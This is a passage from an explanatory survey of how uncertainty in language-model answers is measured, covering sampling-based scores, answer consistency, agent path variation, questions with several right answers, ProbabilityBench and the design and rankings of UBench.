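A researcher who has token probabilities can also combine them with repeated samples. CoCoA, a method from *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025), multiplies the negative log-probability of an answer by its average dissimilarity to the sampled answers, so an answer gets a high uncertainty score only if it is both improbable and unlike the others. With the earlier probabilities of 60% for Paris and 30% for Lyon, Paris scores 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.20 and Lyon scores 1.20 × 0.7 = 0.84.

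Hobelsberger and colleagues tested CoCoA on Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct at temperature 0.7, with ten samples per question. The table compares CoCoA's AUROC with those of sequence probability, mean pairwise similarity over five separate samples, and a single stated confidence. They report pairwise similarity for only two of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Stated confidence | Pairwise similarity | Sequence probability | CoCoA |
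|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.646 | – | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| SQuAD (answers from a passage) | 0.573 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 | – | 0.838 | 0.786 |

Using the ten extra samples was hardly better than using sequence probability for separating right answers from wrong ones, and on GSM8K it was worse. But it lowered the ECE on three datasets, most of all on SQuAD, from 0.122 to 0.062. These ECE results call for some caution because Hobelsberger and colleagues turned sequence probability and CoCoA into confidences by rescaling each within each dataset, so the ECE depends partly on the range of scores in that dataset.

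The comparison with pairwise similarity is also imperfect, because the two methods were not tested on the same task. On TriviaQA, 51% of the answers scored by pairwise similarity were correct, compared with 61% of those scored by sequence probability. Hobelsberger and colleagues also found that accepting only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8 raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 60.8% to 87.1% and kept 264 of 500 questions. They did not apply the same filter to sequence probability, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from sampling.

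Repeating the question made stated confidence better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers on some tasks. On GSM8K, stated confidence from a single call averaged 98.8%, but accuracy was 65.1%. When Hobelsberger and colleagues applied their agreement-weighted score to five runs, AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.736 on GSM8K but fell from 0.700 to 0.690 on TriviaQA.

Xiao and colleagues got a result more favourable to sampling in their study of the consistency hypothesis. They drew 30 answers per question, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and measured similarity by the share of words two answers had in common. On all eight datasets, correct answers were on average more similar to the other samples than incorrect ones were. Correct answers also resembled one another more than incorrect answers did.

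These results are averages, and they hold less reliably for small sets of questions. Xiao and colleagues divided each dataset into random groups and tested the hypothesis in each one. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, about 60% of groups of five or six questions passed. Smaller groups give the test less data, so a failure does not disprove the hypothesis. On two of the three datasets for turning questions into database queries, the pattern was weaker for a model fine-tuned on the task. Xiao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the model's mistakes less varied.

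Each answer's average similarity to the others then served as its confidence score. This gave an AUROC of 0.82 on CoQA, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.74 on Spider, a database-query dataset. Average token probability gave 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62, respectively. Using a geometric mean instead of the ordinary average, which is less sensitive to a few low similarities, raised the AUROC to 0.85 on CoQA and 0.76 on Spider but left it unchanged on TriviaQA.

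One of their baselines, eccentricity, looks faulty. This sampling score measures how far answers lie from the centre of the group, and its AUROC was 0.18 on CoQA, 0.20 on TriviaQA and 0.31 on Spider. Values that far below 0.5 mean the score separates right answers from wrong ones quite well but ranks them in the wrong order, so its sign was probably reversed. With the sign corrected, the values would be 0.82, 0.80 and 0.69. Eccentricity would then match average similarity on the first two datasets. It was also among the best scores for text-only models in LM-Polygraph.

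Xiao and colleagues found that similarity scores outperformed probability scores on TriviaQA, while Hobelsberger and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies used different models, numbers of samples, and versions of the probability score. Xiao and colleagues also scored answers generated at temperatures as high as 1.5. Such answers are more likely to be both wrong and unlike the rest, which would make mistakes easier to detect with a similarity score. A practical test would score the answer a user would receive at the temperature they would choose.

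### How often models repeat their answers

Repeated responses can also show how reliably a model gives the same answer, right or wrong. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) tests open models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, asking each question ten times. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, and MedQA has questions from the US medical licensing exam. The paper counts a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten answers are the same. The table shows the share of consistently answered questions on MMLU-Redux and the average accuracy.

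| Model | Consistent at temperature 0.3 | Consistent at temperature 1 | Accuracy at 0.3 | Accuracy at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 53% | 11% | 59.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 50% | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 87% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 94% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The nine-out-of-ten rule makes the result very sensitive to temperature. If a model gives one option a probability of 60% and another 40% at temperature 1, the chance that at least nine of ten answers agree is about 5%. At temperature 0.3, the same logits give the leading option 79%, and that chance rises to about 36%.

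Pinhanez and colleagues found that larger models were much more consistent, although they tested only three larger models. They warn that larger models may have seen more of the benchmark questions during training, which would make their answers more stable without making them more dependable on new questions.

Average accuracy barely changed between runs, even when individual answers did, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. For Llama 3 8B Instruct at temperature 0.3, the standard deviation of accuracy over ten runs was 0.2 percentage points, although about a fifth of the questions failed the consistency test. Comparing only the total scores from repeated runs would therefore miss most of the variation.

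Two models can also have nearly the same accuracy but very different consistency. On MedQA at temperature 0.3, BioMistral 7B, a model fine-tuned on medical text, scored 37.1% and IBM's Granite 3.0 8B base model scored 36.9%. BioMistral answered 75% of the questions consistently and Granite 29%. On the questions each model answered consistently, BioMistral was right 34% of the time and Granite 60%. A ranking by consistency alone would put BioMistral first, even though Granite's consistent answers were more often correct.

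Keeping only consistent answers can still raise accuracy. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, another medical model, answered 70.1% of MedQA questions correctly at temperature 0.7. It answered 60% of the questions consistently, and was right on 79% of those.

### Agents that take different paths

An agent is a model that works in steps and uses tools such as a search function. Two runs can reach the same answer through different steps, and comparing only the final answers would miss this. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions at temperature 0.7. The models could search for document titles, retrieve a document, or finish with an answer.

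| Model | Accuracy | Different action sequences in ten runs | Accuracy when three runs agree | Share of questions where three runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Llama's runs usually diverged early. On half of the questions, they first took different actions at the second step, compared with 4–6% of questions for Claude and GPT-5.

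Accuracy was 82–87% on questions where a model took at most two different paths, and 41–65% where it took four or more. Part of this gap comes from difficulty, because a hard question can make an agent both take varied paths and answer wrongly. Mehta measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models. After adjusting for it, the correlation between the number of different paths and being right was still fairly strong for Gemini, at −0.49, but shrank to −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama and disappeared for Claude. A user can still treat varied paths as a warning, but these results weaken the claim that they reveal something about the model beyond the difficulty of the question.

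The best measure of variation for each model detected wrong majority answers with an AUROC between 0.62 (Claude) and 0.78 (Gemini). These values are probably a little too high, since Mehta reports the best of several measures for each model. In a separate test with five runs on 100 questions, variation outperformed stated confidence for all three models compared, with the largest gap for Llama (0.74 versus 0.48).

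Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. Answering only when all three agreed worked much better for every model except Gemini. Gemini's agreement on an answer was a poor sign of correctness, but its number of different paths was the best warning of error among the four models' measures.

Mehta also ran the same models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real problems in software projects. The models ranked in the same order of consistency as on HotpotQA (Claude, GPT-5, Gemini, Llama), even though their average number of steps differed by a factor of about eight. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so an exact match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that consistency is a stable property of a model, but it comes from only four models and two benchmarks.

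The variation also affects ordinary accuracy rankings. Mehta reports, from a bootstrap analysis, that single-run evaluations put the models in the wrong order 29.3% of the time. This kind of bootstrap simulates new evaluations by drawing at random from the stored runs thousands of times, and counts how often the order changes.

Close scores on HotpotQA could explain such a high rate. Claude led GPT-5 by 1.9 points and Llama led Gemini by 1.5. If each model's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, at least one of these pairs would swap places in about 29% of single-run evaluations. Variation of that size is plausible with 200 questions. On MedQA, which has 1,273 questions, Pinhanez and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which would correspond to about 1.0 to 1.5 points on a 200-question test. The 29.3% rate would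 be lower for models whose scores are further apart or on a test with more questions, so it is not a general error rate for benchmarks.

Benchmarks can account for this variation in their scores by requiring repeated success on the same task. Mehta cites τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks. GPT-4o succeeded on 60% of single attempts, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for only 25% of tasks. If it had a 60% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row less than 2% of the time, so the model seems to have completed some tasks reliably and others rarely.

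### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

All these studies of repeated responses keep the prompt fixed, so they don't test whether rewording it changes the answer. Suppose that with one wording of a question, a model answers "Paris" in nine of ten runs and "Lyon" in the other, and that a second wording gives the reverse. The majority share is 0.9 with either wording, so the model looks confident, but over all 20 runs each city has a share of 0.5.

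Benchmarks with fixed prompts cannot detect this kind of instability, and those that use several wordings must also repeat each one to separate it from random variation. Rewording also adds error when a paraphrase slightly changes the question's meaning, as it may. Pinhanez and colleagues plan to add equivalent wordings to their own tests, and cite a 2024 study by Patwardhan and colleagues that used both identical and reworded prompts on cybersecurity questions.

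### Why the results do not form one ranking

Vashurin and colleagues describe the research as fragmented, with many studies that cannot be compared. They tried to fix this with LM-Polygraph, which has given researchers common software. Hobelsberger and colleagues used it, as did *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which tested uncertainty methods, and the study that introduced CoCoA. The last two also use PRR as their main metric. But researchers still have to choose models, datasets, temperatures and ways of grading quality, and each choice can change which method performs best.

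PRR is also a poor basis for ranking models because it measures how well a score sorts one model's answers. A weak model with obvious mistakes can have a higher PRR than a strong model whose few mistakes are hard to spot. Consistency allows direct comparison between models, but their sampling settings can be hard to match. Mehta had to add a nucleus-sampling limit of 95% for Gemini 3 Pro before its answers varied at all. Models also change faster than the studies do, and all four that Mehta tested came out in 2024 or 2025.

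Another obstacle is that the kind of uncertainty can differ between datasets. *Why Don't You Know?* addresses this by testing methods on five models in four settings. In one setting, uncertainty comes only from gaps in the model's knowledge, while in another it also comes from questions that allow the output to vary.

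## When does agreement or disagreement between responses mislead?

Disagreement between responses is most useful as a warning when a question has one right answer and the model's mistakes vary between runs. If the model repeats the same mistake, its responses agree even though they are wrong. Correct responses can also disagree with each other when a question has several right answers.

### The same wrong answer every time

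Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied mistakes that a model makes on every run. For each question, they compared the answer at temperature 0 with 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise.

On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. The Qwen models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and the Llama models 1 to 70 billion. These models date from 2024, and the pattern may not hold for current ones.

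Pinhanez's and Mehta's studies of repeated answers give a rough idea of how often a model's answers agree but are wrong. On MedQA, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B was consistently wrong on about 13% of questions, roughly two in five of its errors. BioMistral 7B was consistently wrong on about half of the questions. In Mehta's agent tests, three runs agreed on a wrong answer for 7–8% of questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and for 17% with Gemini 3 Pro.

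How often all the samples agree on a wrong answer depends on the temperature. If a model assigns 90% probability to a wrong answer and 10% to another answer at temperature 1, the chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is 21%. At temperature 0.5, it is 83%. A higher temperature would make the samples disagree in many of these cases, but not in those where the model assigns nearly all of the probability to the wrong answer.

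Tan and colleagues then tested whether uncertainty scores could separate each kind of error from right answers, using the same number of errors in both tests. The table shows the range of AUROC over four models and two datasets, SciQ and TriviaQA. The hidden-state probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise wrong answers. It takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an answer.

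| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe with a second model added | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to fail on self-consistent errors. The samples all agree by definition, so the entropy is zero and no right answer can score lower. The results for the other scores are more informative, because those scores don't use repeated answers and still performed worse on these errors.

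*Position*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that most uncertainty methods are just clustering algorithms, which measure how well a model's answers agree and not whether they are correct. This criticism is fair for scores based only on sampled answers, but it applies less to a probe, which learns from answers already marked right or wrong.

A second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues gave each answer to a second model, trained another probe on that model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores.

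Much of the improvement may come from the second model's greater knowledge. In one test on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874 alone, and combining the two added only 0.005. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B as the second model, the combination reached 0.845. The second model needs only the question and the text of the answer, so a similar check could work for commercial models whose hidden states are private.

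### Several right answers

Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers to the prompt "Name one component of the fire triangle." A model that gives each one a third of the time is always correct, yet its responses have an entropy of 1.10 nats, the maximum for three answers.

*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2025) avoids this problem by asking for every right answer at once. Its benchmark has 2,042 questions with more than one right answer: 642 on world knowledge, 400 on mathematics and 1,000 on common sense. The paper compares these with similar single-answer questions. The table gives the average AUROC. Token entropy was measured on six open models, and the other two scores on a different set of five that includes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

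| Score | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between five responses | 0.787 | 0.781 |
| Token entropy | 0.664 | 0.612 |
| Stated confidence | 0.624 | 0.594 |

Agreement still performed well on average, but results varied by model. On world knowledge, its AUROC fell from 0.816 to 0.621 for Qwen 1.5 7B but rose from 0.758 to 0.850 for Mistral 7B.

The good average is probably due to how Yang and colleagues asked the questions. When the full list is the single right answer, a model that knows all three components of the fire triangle can give that list on every run, so its responses agree. These results therefore don't show that agreement works when a model gives only one of several right answers per run.

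The token probabilities suggest it would not. For correct answers, the highest token probability fell by about one percentage point with each additional right answer a question had, while the sum of the five highest hardly changed. The models were dividing roughly the same amount of probability among more answers.

*Why Don't You Know?* tests this case directly. It turns questions from MAQA into 539 sets, each with three versions of a question. One version has a single right answer, one asks for any one of several right answers, and one is too vague to answer without clarification. GPT-5 graded the responses, accepting any valid answer to the version with several right answers and only a request for clarification on the vague one. The table shows the average PRR over five models. The last column mixes vague questions with questions that have one right answer.

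| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | Vague questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Degree score | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods in the study performed worse when the questions allowed several answers. Stated confidence had the largest drop in performance, although it remained competitive for GPT-4.1.

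Vague questions can also make agreement misleading. A model asked "When did the war end?" could answer "1945" on every run, even though the user didn't specify which war. The models in the study almost never asked for clarification and instead chose one interpretation to answer. For Gemma 3 12B, uncertainty scores were lower on vague questions than on questions it got wrong. Data uncertainty can therefore raise the spread when a question has a range of right answers, or leave it misleadingly low when the wording is vague.

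### Why spread cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain the failure mathematically. They write $p^*$ for the true distribution of answers and $p$ for the model's distribution, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p^*(y)}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

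The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero only if the model's distribution matches the true one.

When a question has one right answer, data uncertainty is zero and model uncertainty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. High spread then guarantees high model uncertainty. If the model gives no answer more than 60% probability, the right answer has at most 60%, so model uncertainty is at least 0.51 nats.

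Low spread comes with a weaker guarantee, because the model may be sure of a wrong answer. Tomov and colleagues can only put an upper limit on how often this happens. Suppose that model uncertainty averages 0.3 nats over all questions and that, on half of them, the model gives one answer a probability of at least 95%. By their formula, at most 20% of those confident answers can be wrong. The guarantee therefore allows even a model that performs well on average to give consistent but wrong answers to some questions.

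Both guarantees disappear when a prompt has several right answers. For example, a model might give heat, fuel and oxygen a probability of one third each for both "Name one component of the fire triangle" and "Which component of the fire triangle makes up a fifth of the air?" The spread of its answers is then the same for both prompts. If the three components are equally likely answers to the first prompt, the model's distribution is exactly right and its model uncertainty is zero. Only oxygen is right for the second prompt, so the model uncertainty there is 1.10 nats.

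Tomov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for every distribution a model could have. If the true distribution equals the model's, model uncertainty is zero. If the only right answer is the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability, model uncertainty is at least $\ln K$, because with $K$ possible answers that probability is at most $1/K$. No formula that uses only the model's distribution can distinguish these cases. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because it only gives a better estimate of the same distribution.

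To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true answer distributions for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, an older set of ambiguous questions. They counted how often each answer appears as a stated fact in English Wikipedia. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, or about 35%, 36% and 28%.

They then measured how well each score ranked questions by model uncertainty, using a version of AUROC for graded outcomes, where 0.5 is again chance. The table gives the range over base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. TriviaQA is the comparison because its questions have one right answer.

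| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 30 samples | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| SAR, 30 samples | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement between the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On the questions with the most data uncertainty, many scores ranked the model's uncertainty in the wrong order. Semantic entropy was also less useful on MAQA with larger models. In the Gemma 3 family, its performance fell from 0.69 with 1 billion parameters to 0.52 with 27 billion, while on TriviaQA it rose from 0.78 to 0.93. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often haven't learned any of the right answers, so more of the variation in their responses comes from missing knowledge.

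The proof is convincing, but the experiment's definition of error has a weakness. A model that always answers "heat" when asked for one part of the fire triangle is always right. Yet Tomov and colleagues would give it a model uncertainty of about 1.9 nats, because it never mentions fuel or oxygen. Instruction-tuned models often repeat one answer in this way, and have zero entropy on most questions. Some of the poor results for these models may therefore reflect a mismatch between their answers and Wikipedia's frequencies, which matters little to a user who wants one correct answer.

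This objection doesn't fully explain the poor scores. Base models also did poorly on MAQA, and *Why Don't You Know?*, which accepts any valid answer, still found a clear decline. However, the methods it tested still did much better than random rejection, so "near-random" understates how well they would perform for such a user.

### Can the score be repaired?

Reference distributions improve the test but not the score itself, because a user asking a new question has no reference distribution for it. They are also only estimates. When Tomov and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with two other collections of text, the result for semantic entropy on MAQA with Gemma 3 12B stayed between 0.53 and 0.55. However, they acknowledge that nobody has shown that a model with unlimited training data would reproduce such frequencies.

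Clarifying the question can help when its wording is vague. A researcher can split "When did the war end?" into one question about the First World War and another about the Second, then measure the spread of answers to each. If the model always answers "1918" to one and "1945" to the other, the uncertainty came from the wording. This would work even if the model had answered "1945" on every run of the original question. But it can't help with the fire triangle example, because the wording is already clear. Yang and Tomov both make this point about questions of this kind.

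Adding other models also only partly solves the problem. Using a second model exposed many self-consistent errors in Tan's tests, but disagreement between three models was no better than chance on MAQA. If three models are asked to name something a fire needs, and one always answers "heat", another "fuel" and the third "oxygen", they disagree completely although all three are right.

Tomov and colleagues also tested a method designed for questions with several right answers. It adds a wrong answer to the prompt and checks whether the model's own answer changes. In theory, this happens less often when the model has learned the right answers, but the method scored only 0.53–0.60 on MAQA. They recommend training models to represent their own uncertainty instead, though they did not test this.

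Choosing questions with one right answer is still the usual fix, and for now the most practical one. If a question has a short, fixed set of right answers, asking for all of them makes agreement between responses meaningful again.

### Checking a score against known probabilities

Real test questions usually have one recorded answer, which makes it hard to check a stated probability. If a model gives a company a 70% chance of default and the company defaults, the true chance could have been 40%, 70% or 95%. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages over many cases, but a model that gives every company a 70% chance can then look perfectly calibrated even if half of them have a 90% chance of default and half have a 50% chance. The conformal guarantee is also an average over questions.

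*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of missing information by simulating the process that produces each outcome. It uses three artificial worlds, in which models predict whether a paper will be accepted, a company will default, or an AI agent has hidden a secret letter in a file name.

In the file-name world, an agent generates an identifier of 16 random letters. Half the time, it replaces one of them with the secret letter, at a position that depends on the type of report. The model sees the identifier, the report type and a range of letters that includes the secret one, but not the rule for the position. Suppose the range covers eight letters and the letter at the relevant position falls within it. This always happens if the agent hid the secret, and happens by chance 8 times in 26 if it did not. Since the two cases are equally likely beforehand, the probability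 that the agent hid the secret is:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 8/26} = \frac{26}{34} \approx 76\%$$

In the other two worlds, eight factors affect the outcome, along with a random adjustment that the model never sees. Software calculates the exact probability of acceptance or default by checking what share of all the hidden states that fit the visible information lead to that outcome. Dai and colleagues can make the outcome less predictable by hiding one or two of the factors. A fixed template turns the visible information into a short memo without adding or losing any.

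The score is the KL divergence between the exact probability and the one the model reports. If the exact probability is 26/34, a reported 50% scores 0.15 nats and a reported 99% scores 0.55. Computing the score requires no recorded outcomes, and it penalises errors that ECE can miss.

Dai and colleagues tested eight general text generators and eight "decision models". Each model saw 25 memos with their outcomes before predicting new cases. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence in the peer-review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Perplexity Decider, a decision model, was the cheapest in all three. For each world, Dai and colleagues also listed the models that no other model beat on both cost and accuracy. Decision models made up 10 of the 14 entries on these lists.

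More examples didn't always help. In the peer-review world, going from no examples to 50 lowered divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 for Jev, another decision model, but divergence rose from 0.199 to 0.411 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's results varied considerably between repeats of the experiment, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Dai and colleagues also used the known probabilities to test the usual evaluation methods. They estimated multicalibration error, which measures calibration separately within subgroups, from recorded outcomes. The estimated error of the exact probabilities was positive at every sample size they tried, although the true error is zero. A benchmark that relies on recorded outcomes could therefore show miscalibration that is only sampling noise.

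ProbabilityBench tests the probabilities a model reports, not the spread of its responses. Asking a model the same yes-or-no question many times and comparing the share of "yes" answers with the exact probability could be unfair. If the chance of default is 76%, a model that always gives the more likely outcome will answer "yes" every time, so its responses have zero spread even though it makes the best possible prediction.

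A matching test of spread would need to check whether spread is higher when the model's reported probability is further from the truth. It would also need to vary data uncertainty and model uncertainty separately. The simulated worlds partly allow this, since hiding factors changes data uncertainty and changing the examples affects how well the model can learn the rule. A score that measures only model uncertainty should rise with the model's error, but not just because the outcome has become less predictable.

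Such a test would need a fixed temperature and many runs. Estimating a 76% share of "yes" answers with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 450 runs per case. The test would also need worlds with more than two outcomes, because the fire-triangle problem involves several right answers and all three worlds in ProbabilityBench end in yes or no. Even then, it would only test rules that a model learns from examples in the prompt. The questions that Tomov and colleagues took from MAQA and AmbigQA are closer to ordinary factual knowledge, but they come with only estimates of the true probabilities.

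## What does UBench (Wang et al., 2024) measure?

UBench measures how well a language model's stated confidence in a supplied answer matches how often such answers are right, not how much the model's responses vary. In *UBENCH*, Xunzhi Wang, Zhuowei Zhang and colleagues (2024) show a model a question with one candidate answer and ask how likely that answer is to be correct. The model replies once, at a temperature close to zero, by choosing one of ten confidence ranges. "Wang et al. (2024)" could also refer to the paper by Zhiyuan Wang and colleagues on ConU, a method that does sample repeated answers.

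Wang and colleagues offer UBench as a more efficient alternative to repeated sampling. Comparing responses takes several calls per question, and the method of Ye and colleagues needs either logits or many samples. UBench needs one call and no access to the model's internals, and it usually had lower calibration errors than rival methods in the paper's own tests. But each call covers only one candidate answer, so rating all four options of a multiple-choice question would take four calls, and the four confidences might not add up to 100%.

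The paper often describes a model with large calibration errors as having "higher uncertainty", which can confuse readers. A model that puts 95% confidence in wrong answers has large calibration errors but shows almost no uncertainty. UBench's scores are easier to interpret as measures of miscalibration.

### How UBench builds its questions

Wang and colleagues took 500 items from each of 24 public datasets and kept 11,978 of the 12,000. Four datasets test language, such as grammar and word meaning, and five test knowledge. Another eight test understanding, including reading comprehension and everyday situations. The last seven test reasoning, mostly through school arithmetic.

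Each item pairs a question with a right or wrong answer. For example, one item has the question of when Universal Studios became a theme park with the right answer, 1964, and another has the question of who might wear dark glasses indoors with the wrong answer "glove compartment". If a dataset had wrong options, the researchers picked one at random. Otherwise, they asked a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to write a wrong answer similar to the right one. Two people reviewed each item, and a third joined if they disagreed.

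UBench tests how well a model judges answers it is given, which may differ from how well it judges its own. A model can reject a wrong answer like "glove compartment" without knowing much, but it would find it harder to reject a wrong answer it might have given itself. ConfidenceBench is closer to ordinary use in this respect, because the model chooses an answer and then rates it. GPT-4 wrote some of UBench's wrong answers and also took the test, and it is unclear whether this helped or hurt its score.

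The prompt contains a role for the model, an instruction to think step by step, and ten options from A (0–10%) to J (90–100%). Wang and colleagues first asked models to choose an answer and report their uncertainty as a number, but most models didn't use a consistent format. A letter is easier for the model to produce and simple for software to read.

Wang et al. compared the two prompts on Mistral 7B, using three scores calculated from logits and three samples of 100 questions from SWAG, a dataset about what happens next in everyday situations. The prompt with ranges lowered the ECE for two of the scores, from 25.1% to 17.8% and from 19.2% to 11.6%, but raised it for the third, from 18.8% to 23.9%. These results support the design only indirectly, because UBench uses the letter the model chooses rather than its logits.

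### From a letter to a score

Software converts each letter to the midpoint of its range. If A is position 1 and J is position 10, the formula is:

$$\text{confidence} = 0.1 \times (\text{position} - 1) + 0.05$$

A choice of C therefore counts as 25% confidence, and J counts as 95%. The software then groups items by the range chosen and compares the confidence with the share of candidate answers that are right. UBench summarises the gaps with four metrics, all in percentages, where lower is better:

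- ECE averages the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more items.
- Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any range.
- Average calibration error (ACE) gives every range the same weight, however few items it contains.
- Thresholded average calibration error (TACE) does the same but uses only ranges above 50%.

GPT-4's results on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, are a simple example. Wang and colleagues report only the four scores for this dataset, but the following counts reproduce all of them.

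| Range chosen | Items | Right answers | Share right | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 88 | 1 | 1.1% | 5% | 3.9 points |
| 90–100% | 112 | 99 | 88.4% | 95% | 6.6 points |

The ECE is 0.44 × 3.86 + 0.56 × 6.61 = 5.40%. The MCE is the larger gap, 6.61%. The TACE is also 6.61%, because only one of the two ranges is above 50%. The ACE is the plain average of the two gaps, 5.24%.

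The paper doesn't state what share of the candidate answers are right, but these counts include exactly 100 right answers out of 200. GPT-4's scores on two other arithmetic datasets, GSM8K and SingleEq, are consistent with the same split. Probably half of the candidate answers in the whole benchmark are right, although three datasets are too few to be sure.

### What the 20 models scored

Wang and colleagues calculate each metric for each dataset and average the results over all 24. They then rank the models by the mean of the four metrics. The table shows 11 of the 20 models.

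| Model | Mean | ECE | MCE | ACE | TACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.92 | 13.64 | 47.75 | 20.90 | 21.39 |
| Qwen-max | 26.66 | 18.46 | 45.06 | 21.33 | 21.77 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 27.15 | 19.75 | 47.76 | 20.43 | 20.67 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 28.16 | 20.64 | 50.46 | 21.15 | 20.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 29.02 | 13.00 | 54.65 | 23.18 | 25.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.31 | 19.65 | 52.87 | 23.16 | 21.54 |
| GPT-4 | 30.13 | 17.65 | 50.43 | 24.25 | 28.21 |
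| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.09 | 21.19 | 56.45 | 24.06 | 26.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.59 | 18.56 | 60.49 | 27.04 | 32.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.65 | 27.45 | 59.81 | 27.19 | 28.14 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 40.67 | 25.23 | 70.25 | 30.13 | 37.05 |

GPT-4o ranked first and ChatGLM3 6B last. The three best closed models averaged 27.11 and the three best open models 28.11, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the best open models are about as reliable as the best closed ones.

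Small differences in this ranking mean little. Because of the cost, GPT-4 answered only a third of the items for the main ranking, where it scored 30.13. It answered a fifth of the items for the temperature test and scored 26.80 with the same default settings. That 3.3-point difference is larger than the 2.2 points between first place and fourth.

The ranking also depends on the choice of metrics. Qwen 2.5 72B would come first by ECE alone, and ChatGLM3 would rise from 20th to 15th. The other three metrics can depend heavily on ranges that contain very few items. On SingleEq, GPT-4o had an ECE of only 5.34% but an MCE of 85%. The range with that gap can't have contained more than about 6% of the items, or the ECE would have been higher. Yet SingleEq is GPT-4o's worst dataset by the mean of the four metrics, with a score of 45.50.

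It did better by this measure on Cosmos QA, a reading test that requires common sense, with a mean of 34.01, even though its ECE there was 42.11%. If half the candidate answers are right, a model that put all of them in the lowest range, or all of them in the highest, would have an ECE of 45%. Llama 3.1 70B and the three smaller Qwen 2.5 models also had an ECE between 42% and 44% on Cosmos QA, so each of the five models may have accepted nearly all the answers or rejected nearly all of them, right or wrong.

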